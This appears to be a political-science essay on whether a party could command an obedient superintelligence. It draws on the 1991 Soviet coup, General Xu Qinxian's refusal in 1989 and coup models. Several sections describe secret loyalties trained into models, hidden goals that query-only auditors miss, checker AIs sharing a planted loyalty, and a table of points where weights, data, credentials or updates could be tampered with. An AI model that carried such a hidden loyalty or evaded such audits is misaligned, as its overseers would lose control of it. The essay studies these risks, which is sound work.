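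At first the army obeyed the committee. *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (1995), a study from the US Institute for National Strategic Studies, finds no evidence that any general refused Yazov's orders when he briefed the high command. Tanks from two divisions entered Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, and his supporters gathered at the Russian parliament building, known as the White House.

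On 20 August, generals and KGB officials met to plan an assault on the building. Pavel Grachev, who commanded the airborne troops, testified that he doubted the plan but "kept my opinion to myself". Meanwhile, he and the air force chief, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, were privately promising Yeltsin's side that they would defy an order to attack. That night Yazov heard how large the crowd around the building was and told the troops to halt. In the morning the ministry's leaders decided to withdraw them from the capital.

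Accounts differ on whether the army disobeyed. The Moscow Times' *The Military's Role in Defeating the Coup* (2011) reports that commanders refused an order to use force, partly because the plotters would not put it in writing and the generals expected to be blamed for any deaths. *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* concludes that the crowd deterred Yazov from giving the order to advance, and that only a few troops changed sides. Lepingwell cites Grachev's account of disregarding ministry orders to the airborne forces, and adds that a planned KGB raid on Yeltsin failed in the same way. But Grachev gave his account after the coup had collapsed, when he had good reason to say he had resisted it. Commanders probably deployed their troops as ordered, then used delay and private promises to avoid using them against the crowd.

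Some of the party's officials in the army reportedly supported the coup. *Leading Plotters in the Armed Forces* (Foye 1991) reports that Moscow Radio named the head of the political administration, one of his deputies and the secretary of the army's party committee among the plotters. According to notes published by RESDAL, a Latin American defence research network, the commander of the Far East district reportedly withheld his support, while several generals in the district's political apparatus strongly backed the coup. These are accusations from the weeks after the coup, not court findings. If they are broadly right, the political officers tried to bring the army in on the plotters' side but could not make it fight.

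The plotters were senior Communists, but they had detained Gorbachev, who was still the party's general secretary. Party discipline required officers to obey the party's leadership, and that leadership had split.

The holders of the nuclear briefcases were on both sides of the August 1991 coup. The plotters had cut Gorbachev off, Yazov was one of them, and Moiseyev later lost his post under suspicion, although he denied taking part. The Moscow Times reported that Moiseyev told an Italian newspaper he had changed the codes while Gorbachev was cut off. If he did, a general decided on his own who could use the weapons.

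### Xi Jinping's lesson and the other reading

Xi has returned to these events several times. Gao (2013), in *Beijing Observation*, published extracts from a private speech Xi gave in December 2012, soon after he became general secretary. Xi said the Soviet military had been "depoliticized, separated from the Party and nationalized", which had disarmed the party. He said a few people had tried to save the country by seizing Gorbachev, but they lacked the means to exert power. He complained that nobody had been "man enough" to resist. Gao Yu is an independent journalist and the text was leaked, but *China's Soviet Lessons* (2013), in The Diplomat, reports that the New York Times independently confirmed the quotations.

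In a January 2013 speech, Xi put ideological failure before organisational failure in his account of the Soviet collapse. The official English text, *Issues Concerning Socialism with Chinese Characteristics* (2024), starts with the Soviet party's repudiation of Lenin, Stalin and its own history. In Xi's account, this caused ideological confusion, party organisations stopped working, and the troops no longer followed the party. The published wording may differ from what he said. According to Palladium's *Xi Jinping in Translation* (2019), Xi spoke behind closed doors, and the party journal Qiushi printed a long version only six years later.

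Chinese officials have built on both speeches. Chan's *Lessons learned* describes a 2022 state television documentary in which a Chinese military theorist named the end of political education as one of the main causes of the Soviet collapse. A contributor to CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of the Soviet Union's Collapse* attributes the current emphasis on ideology to China's domestic priorities, not to new research.

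Xi is right that the Soviet party had lost much of its formal hold on the army by 1991, but his account of the coup is weaker. The plotters included the heads of the army, the KGB and the interior ministry, so they had far more force at their disposal than most conspirators. They failed because they and their commanders would not risk a massacre for a cause that few of them trusted. Political officers were still at their posts and party members served throughout the officer corps, but this did not change the result.

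Lepingwell tested the same question more formally by comparing an explanation based on party penetration of the army with one based on military professionalism. He found that professionalism fitted better. Officers joined the coup because they saw threats to their autonomy and to the unity of the country. Their professional reluctance to intervene in politics then helped to paralyse them.

A third explanation is that the outcome depended on the leader. ChinaFile's *The Anatomy of Collapse*, written a month after the coup, compares Moscow with Beijing in 1989 and finds that the party as an organisation played little part in either. In Beijing, Deng Xiaoping sided with the hardliners, and his authority was just enough to overcome divisions in the army. If Gorbachev had joined the plotters, the Soviet system might conceivably have survived. Xi draws a different lesson from 1989. *Obedience,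 Ambiguity, and Punishment* (Torigian 2026) quotes him telling officers that the party survived because the army stayed loyal to the party's command. But Zhao Ziyang, the party's general secretary at the time, opposed the use of force, so the army was largely following Deng's command.

All three explanations concern soldiers who could hesitate. If the Soviet Union had possessed a superintelligence that obeyed the defence minister, Yazov would not have needed Grachev, and only Yazov's own reluctance would have protected the crowd. If it had obeyed the general secretary, neither the plotters nor Gorbachev, whom they held without a telephone, could have used it. If it had obeyed the Central Committee, it would have received no orders during the coup, because the committee did not meet.

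Within days of the failed coup of August 1991, Gorbachev resigned as general secretary and called on the Central Committee to dissolve itself. The officers who guarded the nuclear weapons kept doing so. The National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* reports that US defense secretary Dick Cheney predicted in December 1991 that 250 or more warheads would leak into other hands, and that none did. The officers belonged to a ministry and could take orders from the Soviet Union's successor states. A superintelligence built to obey only the party would have had no lawful commander left.

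## Making a machine loyal to a party

Commissars, party committees and locked nuclear depots are all responses to an old problem that political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. A force strong enough to protect a ruler can also overthrow him. Coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, according to figures that *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) takes from the political scientist Milan Svolik.

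A ruler can avoid the problem by keeping his army weak, but then an enemy may defeat him. Most rulers want a strong army and look for ways to keep it loyal. Saddam Hussein drew many of his officers from Iraq's Sunni Arab minority, to which he belonged. They did well under his rule and had more to lose if it ended.

### Able generals and loyal generals

The usual theory holds that a ruler runs the greatest risk of a coup when a threat forces him to strengthen the army. McMahon and Slantchev dispute this. A general who seizes power has to win twice, they point out, because he must beat the ruler's guards and then the enemy that the army was supposed to fight. In their model a coup pays only if

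p × (q − b) > c

where q is the chance that the coup succeeds and p the chance that the army defeats the enemy. The general's present position is worth b to him, on a scale where ruling the country is worth 1, and the attempt costs him c. Both chances depend on relative strength, and an army's strength is its resources multiplied by its general's competence.

In an invented example, a general of ordinary ability has three units of troops and the ruler's guards have one, so a coup would succeed three times in four. His position is worth 0.3 to him, and staging a coup would reduce his payoff by 0.2. If the enemy has nine units, his army would win only one time in four. The left side is then 0.11, which is less than 0.2, so he stays loyal. If the enemy has one unit, his army would win three times in four, the left side is 0.34, and he rebels.

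A serious threat therefore makes the general more loyal, and a ruler who knows how serious it is can set pay and troop numbers to match. The ruler risks a coup when the general knows more about the threat than he does. If the ruler equips the army to face nine enemy units and the general learns that only one is coming, the general stands to gain from a coup. The danger shrinks as the ruler's estimate of the threat approaches the general's.

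The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin also traced disloyalty to knowledge, in a 2011 paper on dictators and their viziers. A competent vizier is better at judging an enemy's strength, and therefore when betrayal would pay. The dictator may prefer a less competent man, who costs less to keep loyal. But he will not choose a complete fool, who would waste resources because he could not tell a weak enemy from a strong one. *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, a 2013 article in The Moscow Times by one of the two economists, calls this a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often useless for precise forecasts.

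McMahon and Slantchev reject the trade-off between loyalty and competence. In their model, a general who is twice as able is equally strong with half the troops, and he costs the ruler less. A ruler who fears his army should therefore hire good officers and give them less to fight with. Outside the model, however, a general who loses his tanks keeps his knowledge, which is the source of the danger in both models.

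Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, connects loyalty to what a subordinate could expect without the dictator. An army can also betray a ruler by standing aside while a crowd or a rebellion brings him down. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly for this reason, since such armies often survive a change of regime intact. Grachev's private promises to Yeltsin's side in August 1991 were closer to this kind of betrayal than to a coup. In a later model, Egorov and Sonin find that repression makes the problem worse. It reduces the threat to the ruler but raises the stakes for him, so he values loyalty even more.

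Outsiders often cannot tell whether a ruler is choosing loyalty or competence. In January 2026 China's leadership removed Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, who ran its Joint Staff Department. Official newspapers accused both men of undermining the chairman responsibility system and damaging the army's ability to fight. According to *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026), some foreign analysts stress military capability and others stress internal politics.

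### What obedience would solve

Replacing the general with an obedient superintelligence would seem to remove both problems. By assumption, it would gain nothing from ruling, so no values of p and q would make a coup worthwhile. The party could make it as capable as possible and give it every resource. It would know more about the enemy than its commander did, but would report what it knew. It would not stand aside in a crisis or look for a better employer.

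This holds between the machine and the person it recognises as its commander. But people decide whom it recognises, and can change that decision. Engineers who control a model can retrain or replace it, whereas an officer's loyalty grows over decades out of upbringing, pay and comradeship, and nobody can change it overnight.

If such an engineer can redirect a superintelligence that defeats any opponent, p and q in McMahon and Slantchev's formula are both close to 1, and the condition for a coup becomes 1 − b > c. McMahon and Slantchev assume that this condition holds for every general, because otherwise even a certain victory would not tempt him. The outside threat that kept the ordinary general loyal would no longer restrain the engineer, since he could expect to defeat it. But if a foreign rival also has a superintelligence, p falls, and the enemy again gives him a reason to stay loyal.

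The guardianship dilemma would therefore move from the army to the people who build and run the machine. They would also have the kind of knowledge advantage that is dangerous in both models, because they would know how they had trained the machine and party leaders would mostly have to take their word. A party could pay them well, which raises b, or threaten them with severe punishment, which raises c. It could also lower q by making sure that none of them could redirect the system alone, but it would need to know where redirection is possible.

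### Where loyalty is set

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines an AI system's integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised changes that could compromise its behaviour. The paper applies the idea to the training data, the infrastructure on which the system is trained and run, and the model's weights (the numbers that make up the finished system). A party would also have to guard the text that specifies whom the system obeys, the means of giving it orders, and every later update. No ruling party has run such a project, so the holders in the table are inferences from how China organises its army and AI industry.

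| Point of control | What it settles | Likely holder in a party-run project | What the holder might do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification | Whom the system obeys, and whose order wins in a conflict | A party body approves it; the developer's staff draft it | Word a clause to favour one office |
| Training data | How the system really behaves | The developer's data teams, with party censors | Teach behaviour that the specification does not mention |
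| Stored model | Which system runs | Security staff of the developer or the army | Copy the model or substitute an altered one |
| Access credentials | Whose messages count as orders | A small office close to the commander | Issue orders in his name, or lock him out |
| Computing sites | Whether the system runs at all | Data-centre operators and the troops who guard them | Shut the system down, or keep it running against orders |
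| Updates | What the system becomes next | Release engineers and their managers | Undo any decision made earlier |

The party's leaders would find the specification the easiest to control, since it is a document and they are used to approving documents, but it might also protect them least. Naming the Politburo Standing Committee as commander in the specification has no effect if the system learns from its training data to obey someone else. Security tools can detect a changed line of code, but tampered data are hard to detect once the model has learned from them.

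Access credentials are the closest equivalent to the codes in the Soviet nuclear briefcases. The person who keeps them does not need to know anything about AI. If the general secretary falls ill and his private secretary has the credentials, the system will treat the private secretary's messages as the general secretary's orders and obey them perfectly.

In China, civilian companies and universities lead the development of AI, and the party has extended its committees into private firms. A party-run project would therefore probably start with company engineers whom the party had not trained as it trains officers. The party could move them into the army or send the army's overseers to them. Either way, it would rely on far fewer people than there are in an officer corps. Unlike the plotters of August 1991, a handful of engineers who wanted to redirect a model might not need anyone else's cooperation.

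The party would again have to choose between loyalty and competence when hiring these engineers. Less able engineers would produce a worse machine, or one whose obedience nobody had properly tested. McMahon and Slantchev's advice to hire able people and restrict their resources still applies, because the party could limit each engineer's access to the system. But somebody has to understand the whole system well enough to divide it up, and that person would be hard to restrict.

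China's ruling party has already faced a milder form of this problem in its weapons programmes. It has extended political discipline to elite defence scientists and chief designers, according to Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026), which describes this as a risky exchange of technical autonomy for political control. Targeted investigations might improve coordination without stalling progress, but broad or prolonged ones could break up the small groups of experts on whom the programmes depend.

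### Secret loyalty

An AI system has a secret loyalty if it serves someone other than its official commander and hides it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes this from loyalty that the developer documents openly, which public scrutiny, market pressure and government can at least address. The singular loyalty that Forethought describes is open.

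The position paper reports that researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into publicly available models, and that auditors who can only question the model miss them. It also describes a deployed frontier model that regularly consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. In the most dangerous form of secret loyalty, a model would pursue someone's interests on its own initiative in any situation. A superintelligence would by definition have the awareness and skill to do this, which Banerjee and Aarne thought models still lacked but might soon acquire.

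The usual definitions assume that everyone agrees on who is entitled to know. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* counts a loyalty as secret if the system conceals it from "other legitimate actors", including the developer. Members of a ruling party might disagree about who those actors are. Suppose a general secretary orders the developer to make the system obey him over the Standing Committee, and classifies the order so that the engineers know about it but his six colleagues do not. He might say that the chairman of the Central Military Commission is entitled to give such an order. His colleagues would call it a conspiracy. China's leaders already keep many of the texts behind the chairman responsibility system secret, so a classified specification for the AI would not be unusual.

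Banerjee and Aarne propose four kinds of defence. Developers can secure their infrastructure with access controls, tamper-proof logs and programmes to detect disloyal insiders. They can check where training data came from, and they can examine the finished model. They can also monitor the system in use and block harmful actions, in case the other defences have failed. Banerjee and Aarne judge all four significantly underdeveloped. Their proposals are for the American government, but most of the techniques would work for any commander. A leader could use the same logs and insider programmes to protect a loyalty he had planted himself.

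### A commissar for a machine

A party used to commissars would probably want one for its superintelligence. The commissar could be an official who approves orders, an inspector who examines the system, or another AI.

An approving official could not judge the machine's plans, but he could confirm that the right body had issued an order by the right vote, and withhold his credential if it had not. He would need to know the party's rules and have some courage, but not to understand the plan. The same method suits updates, since two people from different organisations could each hold half of what a new version needs before it can run. As with China's nuclear weapons, though, both people might answer to the same chairman.

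A party inspector would learn very little by interviewing the machine about its loyalty, as a commissar might interview a lieutenant, and would look inside it instead. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked several teams of auditors to find it. Only teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, and a team that could only query the model failed.

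An inspector looking for a hidden goal in the model would need almost all the access and skill that a saboteur needs. The party could let him read the weights without letting him copy or change them, and could keep a log of his work that he could not edit. But he would also have to be a skilled engineer, and he would probably have trained alongside the people he was inspecting. Similar ties had weakened the army's discipline inspectors. The auditing experiment also used a model much less capable than its auditors combined. Nobody knows whether human inspectors could find a hidden goal in a superintelligence, even with full access.

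A second AI could read every log and check every action as fast as the first AI works. It might be the only checker fast and clever enough to be useful. But it would have its own specification, training data and credentials. If one team built both systems from the same data, both could have the same planted loyalty, and the checker would report no problem.

Each of these commissars needs someone to check him, and so does that checker. Ro (2025), in *The 'Second Image' and Contemporary Civil-Military Relations*, notes that the question of who guards the guardians is nearly two thousand years old. The best answer is that the chain can end if the checkers watch one another. The developer could hold the model, a security ministry could control the computing sites, and a party office could keep the credentials. Each could stop the system, but none could redirect it alone. Nobody would have to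 be perfectly trustworthy, because a plot would have to recruit all of them and any one of them could expose it.

Custodians are much less likely to all join a plot if they decide independently. If each of three custodians has a one in ten chance of joining, and they decide independently, all three will join only once in a thousand times. If one patron chose all three and they expect their fortunes to depend on his, the chance could be close to one in ten. In 1991, the heads of the Soviet army and the KGB plotted together despite their separate chains of command.

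A Leninist party can therefore use this reply against a disloyal engineer but has trouble using it against its own leader. The party's rules join every chain of command at the top, where a dominant leader appoints the custodians and can dismiss any who object. The circle could restrain him only if at least one custodian held a post he could not take away.

### How the party directs AI today

China's current controls on AI mostly govern the content that systems produce for the public, and they were designed for systems much weaker than a superintelligence. The party's top leaders set the main lines of policy. In 2017 the State Council issued a plan for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. According to The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* (2024), Xi is the main force behind the effort, although the central leadership has sent mixed signals.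 Premier Li Qiang called for a relaxed environment for the industry while regulators were tightening their rules.

Those rules require AI-generated content to "reflect core socialist values" and forbid content that subverts state power. Interim measures that took effect in August 2023 also require companies whose public services could sway opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. This regulator is also the office of a party commission that Xi chairs, so registering with it means registering with the party.

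Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai built a test of how well Chinese language models comply, and by 2024 they had found that ByteDance's Doubao-Pro was the best at giving ideologically correct answers. The ranking suggests that compliance varied between companies under the same rules, though all the models it compares have since been replaced.

A good score on such a test is also a poor guide to whether the party could command the system. A chatbot that avoids criticising the party will still draft a letter or write a program for whoever is typing. To command a superintelligence, the party would need a way for the system to identify whose orders to carry out and whose to refuse. Content rules do not provide this, since a general secretary and a rival who wanted to depose him could both phrase their orders in flawless party language.

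### What the army says about AI in command

The army has written about this more directly. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, read about 370 articles on military theory that the CMC's newspaper, PLA Daily, published in 2023. Of these, 132 mentioned the military use of AI and 40 discussed decision-making. Some writers expected AI to enter command in three phases. It would first improve a commander's own decisions, for instance by finding similar battles in history. Then it would draft whole operational plans from his guidance, and finally it would dominate decisions from planning to combat. One argument was that AI had a good chance of surpassing most commanders.

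Other articles in the same newspaper insisted that humans would remain the decisive factor in war, at least until a technological singularity. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that the newspaper can keep this promise. Bresnick (2024), in *China’s Military AI Roadblocks*, studied 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 about obstacles to military AI. Many of the specialists who wrote them were uneasy about using systems they could not trust, which might hit friendly troops or escalate a war. Bresnick warns that such articles may not reflect official thinking, and that censorship may have removed others.

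More recent writing is bolder. In January 2025 PLA Daily published an article on war and artificial general intelligence by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, according to the introduction to *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*. Both work at the National Defence University, which trains the army's most senior commanders and answers directly to the CMC. On 30 July 2026 Xi told a Politburo study session that the army should gradually build an "intelligent military system" (Varma 2026, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*). The following month, Bloomberg reported on a journal article by Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, the head of the army's engineering university, who wanted AI to automate decisions in real time. Other military scholars in the same journal preferred that humans and machines decide jointly. Сизов (2026) relays Bloomberg's account in Ukrainian in *Китайські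 військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах*.

These writers mostly ask whether a human or a machine should decide, and say much less about which human. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, published by NBR, an American research organisation that studies Asia, does list political risk among the difficulties of building an eventual "command brain", and it describes AI-enabled command as a distant prospect. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 Chinese journals and newspapers, and confirm that AI has become increasingly central to the army's plans.

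### The commander in the laboratory

In 2024 the army's researchers gave an AI system supreme command, though only in simulated wars. A team under the engineer Jia Chenxing at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang built a "virtual commander" for large computer war games involving every branch of the armed forces. Chen reports in *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander* that the system copied human commanders' experience, habits of thought and personality, including their flaws. Without the system, the war games had produced poor results because they had nobody to act as commander at the level of a joint battle, according to The EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World’s 1st Virtual Military Commander*.

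The virtual commander gave orders without human interference inside the laboratory but had no authority outside it. Chen attributes this restriction to the rule that "the party commands the gun", under which only the Central Military Commission may mobilise the army.

This rule would stop a machine from taking the commission's place, but the commission or its chairman could still command the army through an obedient superintelligence, since the orders would come from the body that has the right to give them. The rule also does not cover the machine drafting every plan while the commission only signs, which the three phases in PLA Daily make likely. The commission would keep its authority, but its members would have little basis for refusing a plan they could not have written and could barely follow.

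Later projects have kept the machine as an assistant. Defense One (2025) describes Aiwu LLM+, a system from a laboratory at the People's Armed Police Engineering University that uses language models to help plan tasks within command information systems. In 2026, researchers at the National University of Defence Technology tested an AI "chief of staff" in a simulated beach landing against five military experts with an average of 12 years' service. The system pieced together battlefield reports and kept track of them when jamming cut off communications.

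Accounts of the result differ. CW Pakistan reports that the system let the command team act 43 per cent faster than before. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* makes the much stronger claim that the AI itself made decisions 43 per cent faster than experienced commanders. The Defense Post, which took its account from the South China Morning Post, also describes a system meant to assist commanders. A system that speeds up staff work does not threaten the CMC's monopoly on command, though it leaves the commission's human members less time to consider each decision.

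## Which instruction counts as the party's

Someone has to approve a plan before it becomes an order, whether an AI system drafts the plan or only helps the staff who do. A machine told to obey the party therefore needs a recognition rule, a test of whether an instruction really comes from the party. "The party commands the gun" cannot serve as that test, because it names nobody. Human officers have often had no better test, but they can follow whatever orders they receive as long as the party's leaders agree. In May 1989 the leaders disagreed, and a general who received their order said that more people ought to discuss it first.

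### The order of May 1989

Students had occupied Tiananmen Square in Beijing for weeks, demanding political liberalisation. On 17 May, at a meeting at his home, Deng Xiaoping decided to impose martial law. Deng chaired the CMC but was not general secretary and had no seat on the Politburo Standing Committee. The general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, was also the commission's first vice-chairman. By Torigian's account, Zhao accepted the decision as legitimate and said it was "better to have a decision", but he refused to enforce it. Most of the Standing Committee thought martial law was a terrible idea. They went along with Deng because he was the party's core leader, and rejecting him would have meant rejecting the party.

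On 18 May Yang Shangkun, another vice-chairman of the commission, passed the order to a group of military leaders. At about four that afternoon Major General Xu Qinxian came from hospital to the headquarters of the Beijing Military Region to receive it. He commanded the 38th Group Army, an elite force based some 90 miles from the capital. His superiors told him to bring about 15,000 armed troops and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles into Beijing by 20 May, as part of a first force of 50,000.

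Xu refused, and he explained why at his secret trial. A six-hour video of the trial appeared online in November 2025. The army filmed the trial on 17 March 1990, according to Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026). The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* (2025) reports that two historians of the protests, Jeremy Brown and Timothy Brook, saw no reason to doubt that the video is authentic.

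Xu told the judges that he had called the protests a mass political movement, which the leadership should handle mainly by political means. If it needed force, the police and the armed police would be enough. If it had to use field troops, it should keep them in the suburbs. He said a commander in battle could see where the enemy was, but in Beijing good and bad people were mixed together. One general who was present testified that the room went silent for about a minute.

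Xu then telephoned his army's political commissar, passed on the order and added that he would not command the operation himself. The next day his fellow officers talked him into leading the troops, and he began giving instructions for the move. He did not know that Yang had decided the night before to strip him of his command. The court reportedly sentenced him to five years in prison.

### What Xu said about the state

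In their indictment, which appears in English in Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025), prosecutors alleged that Xu wanted the legislature's standing committee and the full State Council to discuss the use of troops. They also alleged he had said that the state should issue such an order, and that it was "inappropriate" to issue it in the party's name. Liu Zhenhua, the military region's political commissar, testified that he had heard Xu say this. Such a statement would have been more serious than reluctance because it challenged the party's right to command the army at all.

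Xu denied it. In the record that Human Rights in China published as *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), he said he had suggested that the Politburo, the State Council and the CMC meet to discuss the matter. He had added that the National People's Congress could discuss it too, because the army had become part of the state system. He said of an order issued by the state, "that concept was not in my mind". He complained that many witnesses had added to their testimony later.

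Torigian suspects that Xu did mention the legislature but did not deny that the party commanded the army. An officer of Xu's rank would hardly have disputed that principle, and Xu told the court that even a junior officer understood it. Both sides had a motive to distort what he had said. Xu may have played down his words to avoid a heavier sentence. The prosecutors knew that party leaders had feared losing control of the legislature during the protests, and wanted to make clear that it had no independent role. Torigian's reading is the most plausible one available, though he presents it as a hypothesis.

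Even by his own account, Xu had proposed that several bodies discuss an order he had already received. When the presiding judge asked whose order it was, he said his impression was that it came from the CMC's headquarters. Asked who had decided on martial law, he named the party's Central Committee, the State Council and the CMC, but said he knew this "now". On the afternoon of the order, he apparently had to rely on what his superiors told him. A machine would have the same difficulty unless it could verify for itself who had met and what they had decided.

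Some officers applied a stricter test. On 24 May 1989 Yang said that people in the military believed an order was legitimate only if Deng, Zhao and Yang had all signed it. Liu Yazhou, a prominent political commissar, later claimed that Xu had refused because Zhao's signature was missing. If the three-signature test had been the real rule, Zhao could have blocked martial law by declining to sign.

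Xu gave the court a much humbler explanation, that he had a poor memory and that a written order would make mistakes easier to investigate later. A superior had reminded him that written orders often followed spoken ones, and he had accepted this. Other accounts say he refused to sign a deployment order. But Wu Renhua, an independent historian who helped circulate the video, told The New York Times that the trial shows leaders giving the martial law orders orally, with no paper trail.

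### Carrying out a decision one disagrees with

Xu believed that a written party rule supported him. In February 1980, after the Cultural Revolution, the party adopted *On Several Principles for Intra-Party Political Life*. Like the current party constitution, these rules let a member object to a decision but require him to carry it out in the meantime. They make an exception for a very urgent case in which carrying out the decision would immediately have serious consequences. Xu cited these rules at his trial and in later conversations.

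Events partly supported him. When the 38th Group Army tried to enter Beijing on 20 May without him, residents blocked its way. On 3 and 4 June soldiers killed hundreds of people, or thousands by some estimates. But party leaders could reply that failing to act would have had even worse consequences, and the 1980 rules do not specify who makes that judgment. If each officer makes it for himself, the exception lets him overrule the party in a crisis. If his superiors make it, the exception is redundant, because they can already change their minds.

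The party's later texts make Xu's argument harder to use. The 2016 code on political life states that the main provisions of the 1980 rules still apply, and it keeps the exception for members of a leading group who disagree with a decision of their party organisation. But a member who disagrees with a decision of the party centre may record his reservations only if he resolutely carries out the decision. The code also gives the centre alone the right to decide and interpret major national policies. A strict reader would probably conclude that an officer in Xu's position today has no exception to invoke. Another reader could point out that the party has never withdrawn the 1980 wording.

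The party has also changed its account of who made the decision. Deng made it at home, against the views of most of the Standing Committee, but in a speech in August 2026 Xi Jinping praised his predecessor Jiang Zemin for supporting "the Central Committee's correct decisions" in 1989, according to Outlook India's *Xi Jinping Praises Tiananmen Crackdown, Calls for ‘Indomitable Fighting Spirit’*. A machine would need to establish whose decision it was when the order arrived, whereas party historians can settle such questions decades later.

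### Four recognition rules

Suppose a superintelligence receives an instruction to move troops into the capital. Its designers could have given it any of four rules for deciding whether the instruction is the party's.

Under an office rule, the superintelligence obeys whoever holds a named post, such as chairman of the Central Military Commission. It checks only whether the instruction came from that person.

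Under a majority rule, the superintelligence obeys an instruction if more than half the members of a named body, such as the Politburo Standing Committee, vote for it. This requires a list of members and a reliable count of their votes.

Under a rulebook rule, the superintelligence reads the party's constitution, codes and regulations for itself to determine which organ may decide the matter and whether that organ followed the correct procedure.

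Under a leader rule, the superintelligence obeys whoever is in fact the paramount leader, the person whose word the other leaders treat as final. Formal posts are only evidence of that standing, since Deng Xiaoping was China's paramount leader without being general secretary.

The table applies these rules to 1989 and to three other cases. In June 1957 a majority of the Soviet party's Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, voted to remove Nikita Khrushchev as party leader, but the Central Committee kept him. In October 1976, a month after Mao's death, some Chinese leaders arrested four others, the "Gang of Four". In January 2026 a purge left the CMC with two members, Xi and one vice-chairman. The entries are inferences about how a machine would have applied each rule, given what the leaders did.

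| Case | Office rule | Majority rule | Rulebook rule | Leader rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989: martial law | Obeys Deng if the post is CMC chairman; receives no order to enforce martial law if it is general secretary | Stays still, if Standing Committee members vote as they think | Probably refuses, because the 1980 rules require a collective decision | Obeys Deng |
| 1957: two party bodies disagree | Obeys Khrushchev while his colleagues vote him out | Helps remove him if the body is the Presidium; keeps him if it is the Central Committee | Waits for the Central Committee, the higher body | No answer until one side wins |
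| 1976: arrests after Mao's death | No answer, because Mao's post is vacant | No answer, because the Standing Committee's four surviving members are split two against two | Probably refuses to help, because no party organ has approved the arrests | No answer, because nobody has yet replaced Mao |
| 2026: two members on the CMC | Obeys Xi | No answer if the two disagree | Obeys Xi, because the chairman has the final decision | Obeys Xi |

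The office rule is the quickest to apply, but its result depends on which post the designers choose. In 1989 that choice alone would have decided whether the machine enforced martial law. The rule also works badly when colleagues try to remove the office-holder, because he would command the machine until they succeeded and could use it to stop them.

A majority rule would protect committee members from a colleague who acted alone, provided that they dared to vote against him. It is doubtful that Zhao and his colleagues would have dared in 1989. Zhao opposed martial law but still thought a decision was better than none, and his colleagues deferred to Deng although he had no seat on their committee. If the machine had required a vote, Deng might well have got one, and the count would have exposed the members' disagreement only if they had been willing to show it.

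Under the rulebook rule, a machine that relied only on the party's texts in 1989 would have had little basis for accepting a decision Deng made alone. The party's 1980 rules require party committees to decide major matters collectively, by majority vote, and direct members to be loyal to the party's organisation and principles, not to any individual. Deng commanded the army for the party, but at that time only the state constitution, which places the army within the state, gave the chairman of the military commission overall responsibility for its work. A machine that also relied on the state constitution would therefore have had a stronger basis for accepting his decision.

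The leader rule comes closest to describing how the party worked in 1989, but it fails whenever the leadership is in open dispute. If a superintelligence applies the rule and misjudges which of two rivals is stronger, its obedience will probably make that rival the stronger one, whereas a historian's mistake would not change the outcome. The losers can then be treated as if they had never been the party. In the winter of 1980–1981, a special tribunal tried ten deposed leaders, including the Gang of Four, for conspiring to take over the party, the state and the army (Cook, *China's Gang of Four Trial*). If a superintelligence had sided with the four in 1976, their opponents might have faced that charge.

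Under three of the four rules, Xi's instructions count as the party's in 2026. Designers who tested the rules only against present conditions would see little difference between them until the party next split.

Designers could also combine the rules, as the officers who believed three signatures were required had in effect done. The designers might require both the chairman's order and a majority of the Standing Committee, much as Cunningham describes for nuclear weapons. That would have given Deng's opponents a second chance to stop martial law in 1989. It would also leave more cases without an answer, so the designers would have to decide what the machine should do until there was one.

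Doing nothing would usually help one side. In 1989 it would have favoured those who wanted to keep talking to the students, and in 1976 whichever group had enough loyal soldiers to act without the superintelligence. And if the superintelligence already ran air defence or the power grid, it could not stop working while the party settled its quarrel.

### The machine as the party's judge

A superintelligence that used the party's rulebook to identify the party's instructions would have to interpret the party's texts. This would quickly become political, as with the order to move troops into the capital. If the matter is military, the chairman may now decide it. If it is a major political issue, the party constitution requires a collective decision, except in an emergency. Martial law in 1989 was both. In such a case, the superintelligence would itself determine who commanded it, because it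 would have to choose which rule applied, decide whether the emergency was real, and then consider whether carrying out the order would do immediate and serious harm.

One defence of this arrangement, that the machine would check instructions rather than judge them, is only partly right. The machine could check who signed an order, how many members voted, and whether all of them had notice of the meeting. These checks alone might stop a general secretary who invented a vote. But nobody can measure whether an issue is "major" or a consequence "serious", and party members who accept the same rules would disagree about both. The machine would have learned its answers from examples that its developers chose, so the developers would have settled part of the dispute in advance.

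The machine could send doubtful questions to the party centre. That would respect the 2016 code, which does not allow anyone else to interpret major policy. It would work well enough when a province misread a central decision. If the centre itself were divided, the machine would have to decide which faction counted as the centre before it could refer that same question.

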